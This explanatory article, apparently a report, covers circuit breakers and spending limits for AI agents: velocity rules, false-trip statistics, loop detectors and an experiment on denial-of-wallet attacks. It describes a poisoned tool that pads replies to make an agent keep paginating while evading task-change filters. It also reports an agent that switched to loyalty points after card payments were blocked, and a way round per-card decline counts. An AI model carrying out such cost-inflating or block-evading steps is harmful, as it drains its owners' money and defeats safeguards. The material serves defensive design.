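Issuers and merchants set velocity limits for people, who sleep at night and rarely place ten orders in a minute. An agent restocking an office may do all its buying in one batch at 3 a.m. RisingWave's *Velocity Rules for AI Agents* describes a shopping assistant that places temporary holds on a card at several shops to check availability. This can trip a fraud filter because it resembles card testing, in which thieves run small payments to find stolen cards that still work. Raising the limits for everyone would also let thieves make more attempts.

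RisingWave, which sells a database for this kind of monitoring, suggests comparing an agent with its own past behavior and with other agents that do the same job. It also treats evenly spaced payments as suspicious, on the theory that real work is irregular. That test seems doubtful for agents, since many run on a schedule. In RisingWave's invented data, a harmless finance agent makes payments exactly 90 seconds apart and passes only because the test needs four intervals and the agent has two. Two more payments on the same schedule would have triggered an extra security check.

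Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, expects rules built for humans to produce more and more false positives, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Its founder told Financial IT that a legitimate agent and a malicious bot "look almost identical" to today's systems. The company sells a remedy and gives no error rate.

Some agents that look like card testers may well be testing cards. *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse* (Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that HUMAN Security, a fraud-prevention company, identified as Perplexity's Comet browser. Over two days, the agent tried to add 11 different credit cards to one retail account and tried six times to complete a payment, with some attempts only seconds apart. HUMAN blocked all the card payments. The agent then tried the account's loyalty points, failed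 once, and completed a purchase with them.

Eleven cards are hard to explain innocently, but HUMAN calls this only "potential" abuse and doesn't report that any of the cards were stolen. HUMAN's blocks also shaped the sequence. An agent with an honest instruction to fix a payment problem might also turn to loyalty points once every card had failed. This is also only one case, chosen by a company that sells controls for agents.

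The case shows a weakness in counting declines per card. Six payment attempts spread over several cards wouldn't bring any one card close to ten declines. A thief could try any number of stolen cards once each without triggering such a rule. The shop would have to count by account or by agent instead, and include attempts to add a card.

Nobody seems to have published a measured decline rate for agent purchases, or the share of those declines that were mistakes. PYMNTS's *The Intelligent Spend Shift* reports that Visa's partners had completed only hundreds of agent purchases by the 2025 holiday season, so there was little to measure at first. Agents also make false declines harder to notice. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that a person whose card fails may call the bank, but an agent may drop the purchase or go to another shop without telling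 anyone. Switching shops also starts a new count under the networks' rules, so an agent could be declined ten times at each of ten shops without any merchant owing Mastercard's daily fee.

### Telling the issuer that an agent is paying

An issuer can apply different limits to agents only if it can recognise them, which is difficult when an agent types its owner's card number into a website. Several banks worry about this practice. NatWest and Bank of America are among those asking for disclosure whenever AI takes part in a payment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number a customer gave them, while cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work if the customer allows it.

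The networks want agents to pay with their own credentials. Visa has introduced substitute card numbers for agents, and more than 150 issuers are testing whether their systems can tell a person from software. Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, is at an earlier stage in Europe, where in March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called the first live agent payment.

If an agent had its own number, the issuer could allow it 60 payments a minute and its owner five. The issuer could also freeze the agent's number and leave the owner's card working, so a mistaken freeze would do much less harm. Neither network appears to have published separate limits for agents yet. A separate number could also make Visa's retry limit easier to get around, because an agent with both numbers could use up 20 retries on one and then start again on the other.

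Stripe gives the agent a virtual card that works for a single purchase. This limits what a hijacked agent can do with the card, but it makes per-card counts useless for detecting a loop, because each purchase uses a new card. The issuer would have to link the cards to the agent or its owner to detect the loop. Merchants complain that these cards count as commercial and cost more to accept.

Identifying the agent wouldn't have settled the Comet case, because HUMAN already knew which software was paying but not what the account's owner had asked for. American Express wants agents to supply that information, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer approves instructions, such as which merchant to use and a maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential tied to them. The issuer can then compare the purchase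 with the instructions before the money moves.

If each approval covered only one purchase, this could also stop a retry loop in which every payment succeeds, because the second order would have no approval. An approval for "office supplies up to $100" would let the loop continue until it had spent $100. American Express published the framework in October 2026 and had no live integrations at the time.

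## Choosing a threshold: one purchasing agent worked through

The vendors described so far don't publish their rates of false trips, but an operator can estimate one from how often an agent normally buys. The invented agent in this section orders spare parts for a chain of repair shops day and night, at an average of $10 a part. Its breaker trips at 10 purchases in a minute. When it runs away, it makes 45 purchases a minute, like the agent in the first section, and does no other work. The operator has also set a budget cap of $40,000 a day.

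### False trips by chance

Suppose the purchases arrive independently at a steady average rate, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. One purchase then makes the next neither more nor less likely, but purchases still bunch up now and then by luck. If the average is λ purchases a minute, the chance of exactly *k* in a given minute is

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Adding the chances for 10, 11, 12 and so on gives the chance of a false trip in that minute, and a year has 525,600 minutes.

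| Average per minute | Chance of 10 or more in a given minute | False trips, separate minutes | False trips, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 9 million | one in 17 years | one in 2 years |
| 2 | 0.0000465 | 24 a year | about 160 a year |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 1.6 a day | about 8 a day |

A sliding window trips five to eight times as often because it also catches bursts that straddle two minutes. The last column uses an approximation from Terranova, in *Peak finding through Scan Statistics*. For a threshold of *K* purchases in a minute, it comes to

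false trips per minute ≈ λ · P(K − 1) · (1 − λ/K).

The first two factors give the rate at which a purchase arrives when the last minute already contains K − 1 others. The third keeps one cluster from counting several times. Orford compared the approximation with 10,000 simulations in *The Analysis of Cosmic Ray Data* and found close agreement.

Tripling the average from one to three purchases a minute multiplies false trips by about 6,000. An operator who picks a threshold in a quiet month may therefore get far more false trips in a busy one. The rest of this section assumes an average of two purchases a minute, or $28,800 a day.

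### Orders that arrive together

Real purchases often aren't independent. Suppose a shop sends the agent a list of 12 parts at 9 a.m. every working day, and the agent orders them all at once. The breaker trips at the tenth part every time.

The formula does not predict this. If the agent ordered five such lists a day and nothing else, it would average 0.04 purchases a minute. At that rate, the formula would predict one false trip in about 46 trillion years, but the breaker would trip five times a day.

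Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, has had this trouble with batches. It uses a language model to detect loops, which flagged legitimate work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this partly to the detector not being given the user's request. The detector also didn't compare the details of repeated calls, so edits to ten different files looked like ten repetitions. The fix gave it the request, instructed it to compare the details, and moved its first check from turn 30 to turn 40. An automated reviewer objected that a user's request could contain text that manipulates the detector.

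Users of Cursor, another programming agent, report similar interruptions. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, the detector stopped the agent while it was trying to click a button off the edge of the page. The user resumed the agent, but the detector soon stopped it again, this time without an option to resume. Another user couldn't finish testing a set of tools because the tests required several calls in a row. Cursor's staff called the problem a known issue. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the staff concluded that the detector had mistaken a long run of zeros in a network address for a loop. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, they acknowledged that long tasks with many changes can trigger it wrongly. These reports don't show how common false trips are, since users rarely write about a detector that works.

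### Three ways to let the batch through

The breaker could count dollars instead of purchases. With a threshold of $300 in a minute, a batch of 12 average parts goes through because it costs only $120. A runaway agent buying $10 parts trips the breaker after about 40 seconds. But a single $400 pump also trips it, and a loop that buys $1 gaskets spends $45 a minute without ever tripping it. An operator could use both counts, but the batch would again cause a false trip unless the operator also raised the limit on purchases.

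Another option is to base the threshold on the agent's own history, its baseline. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history produce false alarms. AWS's monitoring software can also learn daily patterns, so it could learn that 14 purchases in a minute are normal at 9 a.m. but not at 3 a.m.

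AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations above normal and a critical alert at three. The standard deviation measures how far a count typically strays from its average, and for a Poisson process it is the square root of the average. Here it is 1.4, so the critical alert would come at seven purchases in a minute. With a sliding window, this alert would go off about 25 times a day. On a bell curve, a count that high would occur in only about one minute in 740, or twice a day, but small counts don't follow a bell curve. Twenty-five alerts a day may be acceptable on a dashboard, but that is too often to freeze an agent.

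AWS also suggests an alert when tool calls reach three times their normal rate. Measured over a minute, this agent's threshold would be six purchases, which it would reach by chance about 70 times a day. Measured over an hour, the threshold would be 360 purchases against a normal 120, which it would practically never reach by chance. A threshold set as a multiple of normal use therefore works better over a longer window.

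AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends continually updating each agent's baseline as its normal behavior changes. But an attacker who controls the agent could then raise its spending by 5% a week, doubling the baseline in about 14 weeks, unless a fixed upper limit stopped the increase.

The most precise solution is an allowance for planned batches. The shop's ordering system registers the 9 a.m. batch with the breaker in advance, as 12 purchases for up to $150, and the breaker leaves those purchases out of its count. If the agent places the whole batch twice, the second batch trips the breaker. At worst, a loop that begins at 9 a.m. can spend the allowance on top of the normal threshold. The agent must not be able to create allowances, or a hijacked agent could approve its own spending.

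With an allowance for each batch, the remaining purchases may be close to independent, and the operator can use the formula again. The result is still worth checking against real data in a shadow mode like Fairvisor's. laravelsecurityaudit's *laravel-ai-circuit-breaker*, a package for web applications, runs in such a mode until the operator turns on enforcement. Even if the breaker would never have tripped in four weeks, the true rate could be as high as 39 false trips a year (with 95% confidence).

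### How many trips are real

If the agent's spending runs away once a year and every batch has an allowance, a breaker with a threshold of 10 trips about 161 times a year. Only one of those trips (0.6%) is caused by runaway spending.

Bayes' rule explains why a seemingly accurate breaker does so badly. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) writes it in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is real = (s / q) · (π / (1 − π))

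where *s* is the chance of flagging a real case, *q* the chance of flagging a harmless one, and π the share of cases that are real. The breaker is about 3,300 times as likely to trip in a minute when the agent starts to run away as in a healthy minute. But only one minute in 525,600 is the start of a runaway, so the odds are still 160 to 1 against.

A fleet of 100 such agents with separate counters has the same share of real trips, but its operator has to handle about 44 false trips a day and a real one every three or four days. At a threshold of 14, each agent would have a false trip about once in six years. The fleet would have 16 false trips and 100 real ones a year, so 86% of trips would be real. If each agent's spending ran away only once in ten years, that share would fall to 38%.

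*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a similar case for computer break-ins. With two real intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that everyone would start ignoring them. Studies of power stations and factories suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm even when half its warnings are real. An operator who doesn't trust a breaker could restart the agent without reading the log, including the one time the agent really is stuck in a loop.

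Many flags are false even when failures are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of these false claims, but half the flagged runs were false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false claim, a far higher rate than that of runaways in this example.

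Acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as a middle course. The time between trips could help with a circuit breaker too. Suppose the breaker resets automatically after the first trip. A loop would trip it again within seconds, but a healthy agent has only a 0.15% chance of tripping it in the next five minutes. Even at a threshold of 10, a second trip in that time is about 80% likely to come from a loop. If there is a loop, it could spend up to another $100 before the second trip. The calculation fails if a healthy agent saves up its refused orders during the freeze and sends them all when the freeze ends.

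### What each threshold costs

A higher threshold causes fewer false trips but lets a runaway agent spend more. Suppose a false trip costs $50 in staff time and delayed repairs. A runaway agent can buy at most *K* parts, costing 10 · *K* dollars, before the breaker trips.

| Threshold *K* | False trips a year | Their cost | Loss from one runaway | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161 | $8,029 | $100 | $8,129 |
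| 11 | 33 | $1,642 | $110 | $1,752 |
| 12 | 6 | $304 | $120 | $424 |
| 13 | 1 | $51 | $130 | $181 |
| 14 | 0.16 | $8 | $140 | $148 |
| 15 | 0.02 | $1 | $150 | $151 |

The cheapest threshold is 14. The general rule is to raise the threshold from *K* to *K* + 1 as long as

C · (F(K) − F(K + 1)) > r · a

where *C* is the cost of a false trip, F(K) the number of false trips a year at that threshold, *r* the number of runaways a year, and *a* the price of a purchase. Going from 13 to 14 saves $43 in false trips and costs $10. Going to 15 would save only $7 and cost another $10. The answer is the same for each agent in the fleet of 100, because both sides grow a hundredfold.

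The operator needs only rough estimates of the costs. The best threshold would be 15 if a false trip cost $200 instead of $50, and 12 if each part cost $1,000 instead of $10. The average purchase rate matters more. At three purchases a minute, the best threshold is 17, and a breaker left at 14 would have about 16 false trips a year.

The table leaves out slow loops. A loop that makes 12 purchases a minute trips a breaker set to 10 but not one set to 14. If it starts at noon, when the agent has already spent $14,400, it can spend the remaining $25,600 of the day's budget in about three and a half hours. If one loop in ten is this slow, a threshold of 14 costs about $2,560 a year more on average, far more than its other costs. A threshold of 12 would then be best for a breaker with only one window, because it is the cheapest that still catches this loop.

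### A short and a long window together

A second window can catch slow loops with fewer false trips. Google's engineers use this method to decide when to wake someone up about a failing service. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, uses the example of a service that may fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days. This allowance is its error budget. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up the budget, and at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

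Google recommends an alert when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. An hour at that rate uses 2% of the budget, so the long window ensures that the problem is serious. The short window ensures that it is still going on, so the alert stops five minutes after the errors do instead of an hour later. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same windows and adds a six-hour and 30-minute pair for slower problems.

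With Google's numbers, the breaker would trip much too late for the purchasing agent. The agent normally spends $864,000 a month, and a runaway would take more than half an hour to spend 2% of that, or $17,280. But the same method works with shorter windows. Suppose the breaker trips only if the agent has made at least 60 purchases in the last 12 minutes and at least 10 in the last minute. The agent normally makes 24 purchases in 12 minutes, so a batch of 12 raises the count to about 36 and goes through without an allowance.

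A breaker with a single threshold of 14 would trip on about 87% of these batches, because two other purchases close to the batch are enough to trip it. With 250 batches a year, that is nearly 220 false trips, which cost about $10,900. The paired windows avoid almost all of this cost, but they react more slowly. They stop a fast loop at 60 purchases, after 50 seconds and about $380 of spending, compared with $130 under the single threshold. They also catch the loop that makes 12 purchases a minute, after it has spent about $430.

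The short window also helps after a reset. If the operator fixes the cause and restarts the agent a minute after the trip, the 12-minute count is still about 58. Without the one-minute condition, two ordinary purchases could trip the breaker again.

The one-minute condition can't use the same multiple of normal spending as the long window, as it would in Google's method. That would set the threshold at five purchases in a minute, which the agent often reaches by chance. Google warns of the same problem in services with little traffic. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure is a 10% error rate for that hour, which is a burn rate of 100.

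A loop that makes nine purchases a minute would still stay under the threshold and spend $5,400 an hour. Google catches slow problems by adding pairs of time windows, the longest lasting three days. Combo's four conditions for blocking a card also combine periods of different lengths.

A breaker that freezes the agent only after several unbroken minutes over the limit can miss runaway spending, because a brief dip resets the timer. Google advises against this kind of rule for alerts for the same reason. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. Each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget, but the alert never goes off.

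### Warn, slow, freeze

A breaker can slow an agent without freezing it. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents as they approach a daily budget and stopping only runaway sessions. It sets limits per reasoning cycle, to catch a single loop; per task, to catch excessive work on one request; and per day, to catch high use that goes on for hours. A task limit of 15 purchases for a list of 12 parts would stop a loop within that task, however slowly it ran.

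The same idea can work within a minute. Suppose the operator gets a dashboard warning at seven purchases in a minute, and the breaker lets through at most ten a minute and queues the rest. It freezes the agent when both paired-window conditions are met. In the daily batch, about four of the 12 parts then wait up to a minute. In a fast loop, the agent buys at most ten parts for $100 before the breaker freezes it after 50 seconds. That is less than it would spend under the single threshold of 14, and the batch still goes through.

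This works only if the breaker counts attempts, including those in the queue. If it counts only completed purchases, slowing the loop also delays the freeze. The loop would then take more than four minutes to reach 60 and would spend about $450, more than it would have at full speed.

The queue could also cause a loop, because an agent that waits only 30 seconds for a reply may treat a queued order as failed and place it again. The breaker should therefore confirm immediately that it has accepted the order and will send it later.

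### Which mistake to prefer

PolicyLayer prefers needless halts to missed loops and advises operators to start with a sensitive threshold, then adjust it. AWS lists both "restricting agents excessively" and unlimited spending among the common mistakes. Its *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* warns that heavy restrictions make agents finish fewer tasks. The experiment in the next section measures this effect for a spending cap.

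PolicyLayer's advice works well for the invented agent if its batches have an allowance. An operator who starts at a threshold of 10 and raises it by one after each false trip reaches 14 after four false trips, at a cost of $200. Observing for four weeks without blocking anything avoids those trips, but there is about an 8% chance of a runaway in that time. The average cost is about $2,000 if nobody notices until the daily cap stops the runaway, and about $170 if someone responds to an alert within five minutes, so observing first is reasonable only if someone is watching.

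Whether it is better to flag too much or too little also depends on what a flag does. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that searches agents' code for loops with no effective limit. In six false alarms, the program found a real loop but overlooked an indirect limit, such as a counter elsewhere in the code. It keeps reporting such loops to avoid missing dangerous ones, though it still missed seven. That is sensible when a false alarm only takes a programmer a few minutes to read, but a false alarm from a circuit breaker stops the agent's work.

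Some users accept these interruptions. One participant in the Cursor discussion came to see the detector as a safety brake, because an agent that keeps failing to click a button wastes many tokens. That user treats each interruption as a signal to give the agent more precise instructions. This is less practical when an agent orders parts at night, because someone is less likely to be at a screen to respond.

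If the breaker misses a loop that the purchasing agent starts at noon, the loop costs $25,600, as much as 512 false trips at $50 each. Even the original breaker, with a threshold of 10 and no allowance for batches, has about 410 false trips a year, so it is slightly better than no breaker. If a false trip costs $100 because mechanics are left waiting for parts, those trips cost $41,000 a year, and the operator would be better off relying on the daily cap alone.

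## An experiment on attacks that run up the bill

One experiment has measured how many tasks an agent fails to finish because of a spending cap. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed cap with one that rises as the agent makes progress. Most of their study concerns denial-of-wallet attacks, in which somebody runs up the victim's bill on purpose, whereas most of the loops described so far were accidents. The study is a preprint, and the team hasn't released its code or data because of the risk of misuse, so outsiders can't yet rerun it.

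### Why an agent pays for the same reply again

Tool replies, like the failed attempts in a retry loop, make an agent's later calls more expensive because the software resends them to the model with each call. If a document search returns 2,000 tokens, the agent's owner pays for them on every call after that.

Suppose the first call has *P* input tokens and each tool reply adds *T*. Then *N* calls use

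N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

input tokens in total. This is the sum from the section on retry loops, with tool replies in place of error messages. For *P* = 1,000, *T* = 2,000 and *N* = 50 it gives 2.5 million tokens, although the conversation itself is only 99,000 tokens long by the last call.

If the agent makes ten calls a minute, the first minute uses 100,000 tokens and the fifth uses 900,000. Spending per minute grows ninefold while the call rate stays the same, so a breaker that counts calls can't detect the increase. A breaker that counts dollars can, but only after the calls have become expensive.

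This growth also happens without an attack. According to the FinOps Foundation, a trade group for managing cloud costs, resending a long conversation can cost far more than the model's answers. Some providers cache text they have recently processed and charge less when it is sent again. The discount is 90% at Mistral and 50% at Groq. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, caching halved the bill at Mistral but saved less than 1% at Groq, where it applied to only 2% of the input.

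### What the attacks cost

The attacker in this study controls one outside tool that the agent already uses, and needs no password or access to the victim's computer. In one example, an agent searches for a report on a data breach. The search tool returns "200 partial matches", padded with useless text, and a suggestion to continue on page 2. The reply has the right format and fits the task, so the agent asks for page 2. A filter that looks for attempts to change the agent's task could miss this, because the task hasn't changed.

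The team tried six variants of the attack, which inflated the model's input, its output or the number of calls. They ran 243 sessions, including ordinary ones for comparison, on six model families. These included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the first call's input. This ratio overstates the attack's severity because each session began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. In five of the six families, the median ordinary session also used 24 to 55 times the input of its first call.

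The dollar figures are more useful. They cover the 78 sessions, out of 256, for which the team had a listed price. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of the nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025.

A limit of $0.10 is four times the highest ordinary cost, but nine sessions are too few to establish that it is safe. Although none of them passed $0.10, the true share of ordinary sessions that would pass it could be as high as 28% (with 95% confidence).

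Such an attack could cost more than $3.40, because the team limited the length and budget of its live sessions. An attacker could also keep several sessions running. In one test, two simultaneous attack sessions together spent about 12 cents a minute. At that rate, losing $10 would take 86 minutes, so the breaker from the first section, which trips at $10 in 60 seconds, wouldn't trip. However, those sessions stopped after two turns, so the rate leaves out most of the acceleration in spending.

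The model sometimes ends an attack by itself, but an owner can't rely on that. In 11 runs of one variant on Llama 3.3, the median session ended after a single call, but the longest session used about 2,400 times as much input as its first call.

### Deleting or shortening old replies

The agent's software could avoid the repeated charges by deleting old replies. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran 144 sessions at Mistral and Groq. In each session, the software kept all earlier replies, deleted them, or replaced them with short summaries of the facts. An ordinary program wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

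In the main cost comparison, keeping everything was 21% to 36% more expensive than deleting or summarising. The tasks were short, and the typical difference was about a hundredth of a cent.

Deletion saved money but made agents fail most tasks that depended on earlier replies. They completed only 2 of 12 such tasks at each provider, compared with 10 and 11 of 12 when they had the summaries. Summaries seem better when a program can recognise the important facts in a reply. They slow the growth but don't limit the number of calls, so the team added its own limits.

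### Four limits and a replay

The limits are in the software that runs the agent, where a malicious tool can't change them. The software checks them before it sends the next call. A turn in the table is one call to the model plus any tool calls the model then requests.

| Defence | What it counts | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | input tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
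| Growth trigger | input added since the previous call | over 5,000, or over 2 times the first call | over 10,000, or over 3 times the first call | over 50,000, or over 10 times the first call |
| Call limit | tool turns in a row / tool calls per turn / tool calls in total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cost breaker | the session's total spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth trigger has one more condition. If *p*₁ is the input of the first call and Δp the increase from one call to the next, the moderate version trips when

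Δp > 10,000, or when Δp > 3·p₁ and Δp > 2,000.

Without the minimum of 2,000, an ordinary reply to a very short first request would look like enormous growth. If the first call has 1,000 tokens, a reply of 3,500 tokens trips the breaker before the second call. The replies of 2,000 tokens in the earlier example don't trip it, but the limit of five tool turns in a row would stop that session at the sixth turn, after 36,000 tokens instead of 2.5 million.

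The growth trigger is the closest of the four to a velocity breaker, although it measures growth per call, not per minute. The cost breaker works like a budget cap for a single session. It can't undo the cost of the call that exceeds the limit, so one attack in a replay reached $0.128 with the limit set at $0.10.

The team replayed recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks and calculated when the limits would have stopped them. All 41 would have ended early under each of the three settings. The growth trigger would have stopped most of them, usually at the second or third turn. When the team removed it from the moderate setting, five of the six attack variants cost between 4 and 15 times as much before another limit stopped them.

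Unlike a recording, though, a real attacker can adapt to fixed thresholds. The team also tested the limits on live sessions, and the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks. The model provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

### Ordinary work that the limits stopped

The moderate growth trigger also did well on ordinary sessions, with two false trips in 1,050, or 0.19%. At that rate, an operator running 1,000 such sessions a day would see about two false trips daily. Both occurred in sessions with an unusually short first request. The team eliminated them by counting every first request as at least 768 tokens, but it found this fix using the same data, so the fix still needs to be tested on new sessions.

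A plain limit of 20,000 tokens per call had no false trips in those 1,050 sessions and stopped all six attacks the team replayed. But each attack ran up about 26% of its cost before the limit stopped it, compared with 5% under the adjusted growth trigger. If an attack costs a dollar or two, an operator might accept the extra spending in exchange for a simpler rule.

The ordinary sessions lasted only about three turns each. The team also ran 60 sessions of harmless work with 8 to 12 steps each. The moderate call limit allows five tool turns in a row, so it stopped every one of these longer sessions at the sixth turn.

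The team then enforced that limit only when the conversation was also growing abnormally. This ended the limit's false trips, and the replayed attacks still failed. But some agents now ran long enough to trip the $0.10 cost breaker, which stopped seven of the 60 sessions before they finished.

### More money for evidence of progress

To reduce these false trips, Zhang and colleagues let the cost limit rise during a session. It starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 once the agent has reached seven of its task's ten milestones. After the tenth, when only the final answer remains, it rises to $0.16.

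The software that runs the agent measures progress against a list of milestones and correct facts for each task, and checks that the agent reaches the milestones in order. Statements by the model or a tool don't count, because agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't, and a malicious tool could report false progress to raise the limit.

The team compared this rule with a fixed $0.10 limit on 24 new tasks in six categories, using Mistral Small 4. An agent did each task once under each rule, in separate sessions, with the other three defences off. To succeed, it had to reach all ten milestones and give exactly the right answer.

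| | Fixed limit of $0.10 | Limit rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Successful sessions | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the limit before finishing | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Tool failures | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The nine false trips account for the whole difference. They also made the fixed limit a poor way to save money. It cut the average cost of a session by 1.3 cents, but the stopped sessions had already cost about ten cents each without producing an answer. Total spending per successful task was 18 cents under the fixed limit and 12 cents under the rising one.

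The $0.10 limit failed here because these tasks cost more than the nine earlier ordinary sessions, which it had seemed to separate from the attacks. Under the rising limit, the median session cost $0.114, about 4.6 times the $0.025 maximum among those nine. In an honest task with many steps, as in an attack, the agent keeps resending a growing conversation, so total cost partly reflects the length of the task.

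TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of identical tasks. If the cheapest run of a task costs two cents, another could cost 60, so no single limit can be set just above the task's normal cost.

### What 24 tasks can show

The difference between the two rules is unlikely to be luck. The team could compare both outcomes in 21 tasks. The outcomes differed in nine, and the rising limit did better in all nine. If each of those nine were a coin toss, a result this one-sided in either direction would happen about 0.4% of the time. The success rates are much less certain. With 24 tasks, the 95% ranges are roughly 35% to 72% for the fixed limit and 74% to 98% for the rising one.

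The order of the sessions also mattered. Under the fixed limit, 4 of 12 sessions succeeded when they came first and 9 of 12 when they came second. Under the rising limit, 11 of 12 succeeded either way. This is probably because Mistral's cache makes the second session cheaper, since the provider has just processed much of the same text. An agent could therefore pass or fail depending on whether somebody had recently run a similar task. If the cache always helped, the results would be more like 9 successes in 12 under the fixed limit and 11 in 12 under the rising one.

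The team had also used measurements from two discarded trial rounds to decide how much text to put in the tasks. The clustering of costs around $0.10 may therefore reflect the design of the test more than the cost of ordinary work. With one-cent tasks, the test would have shown no difference, and with 50-cent tasks, both rules would have failed.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of a higher limit. Nobody tested a fixed limit of $0.16, which would probably have done just as well on honest work, because it would never stop a session that the progress rule lets through. Checking progress has the advantage of stopping a session at $0.10 if it has made no progress. That would save six cents per attack here, or $60 if the limits were $100 and $160. The experiment didn't measure this saving because its 24 tasks included no attacks.

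Tests with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Agents finished nine of 12 tasks under the rising limit, which stopped no sessions. The team calculated that a fixed limit would have let seven of the same sessions finish.

The results are good evidence that a limit chosen using short sessions can stop a large share of longer ones. They don't show how often an operator should expect false trips, and they don't justify copying $0.10 or $0.16. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to derive their own thresholds.

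Checking progress is also easier in a test than in practice, because the testers know the right answers. It would be fairly easy for the agent that orders spare parts, since its software could compare confirmed orders with the shop's list and count each part only once. For a programming agent, each test its code passes could count as a milestone. But an agent that researches an open question may spend an hour ruling out false leads, which is useful work that wouldn't appear on any list of milestones.

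The team also proposes a hierarchy for who may set or change a limit. The developer defines what counts as progress, while the model provider and the company can each set a limit, and the tighter one applies. Users can lower the limit for their own tasks but can't raise it above what the others allow. The study doesn't describe how a person would restart a session after the cost breaker ends it.

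Few developers seem to have built such limits into tools. The team searched the code of 3,830 public projects that provide or connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Only 71 contained a recognisable limit of any of the four kinds, and none contained all four. This is weak evidence about how well agents are protected, because the search didn't cover the software that runs the agent, which is where the team argues the limits belong.

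### Forcepoint's 500 calls

A simulation by the data security company Forcepoint found a larger difference, but it is much weaker evidence. According to SC Media, a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept suggesting related topics, and the agent investigated them one after another. Without limits on its calls, the agent made 500, which cost $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow one topic into the next, and a circuit breaker, it made one call, which cost $0.02.

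The unprotected run cost $10 because Forcepoint ended it at 500 calls and priced each call at two cents. The source was also a simulated lookup, not a live website. Jyotika Singh, the researcher who ran the simulation, told SC Media that the cost could be orders of magnitude higher without the cap. That is plausible, since a fixed price per call doesn't account for the conversation getting longer, but the simulation doesn't test it.

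The protected agent had three safeguards at once, so the result doesn't show how much the circuit breaker contributed. The reported comparison also doesn't include a legitimate source that suggests several useful topics. This matters because an agent that stops after one call costs little to run but would be useless for most research. Forcepoint hadn't yet seen this kind of attack outside its own tests.

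The scenario comes from a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models, published by OWASP (2026), an open community of security specialists. The list includes "unbounded consumption", which means an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. This risk rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026.

For the new edition, OWASP tested its experts' judgment against thousands of recorded incidents. The higher rank suggests growing concern, but it doesn't measure how often agents overspend. The category also covers other problems, such as people sending a model huge numbers of queries to copy it.

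In another OWASP example, quoted by SC Media, the cost per turn of a growing conversation rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100, while each request stays small enough to avoid the rate limits. If the cost rises evenly, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total. At ten turns a minute, spending would never exceed $5 a minute, so the breaker set to $10 a minute would not trip either. A per-session limit like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study would stop the session at whatever total the operator had chosen.

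Such a session can happen without an attacker. Forcepoint also blames badly configured automation and long-running sessions, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. Singh thinks the harder problem is deciding who should notice. Security teams rarely look at the cloud bill, and finance departments rarely examine how an agent works. If a breaker freezes an agent in such a company, the alert may go to someone who can't tell whether the agent is safe to restart.

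## Stock markets: automatic halts and their side effects

On 1 August 2012, software at the stockbroker Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, which cost the company more than $460 million. Knight had alerts, but they went to people who didn't read them. A limit on the firm's own orders could have stopped this early. Stock exchanges also have automatic stops, but these halt trading for everyone, in one stock or in the whole market, when prices move too far. Some of those halts may have done more harm than good.

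### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

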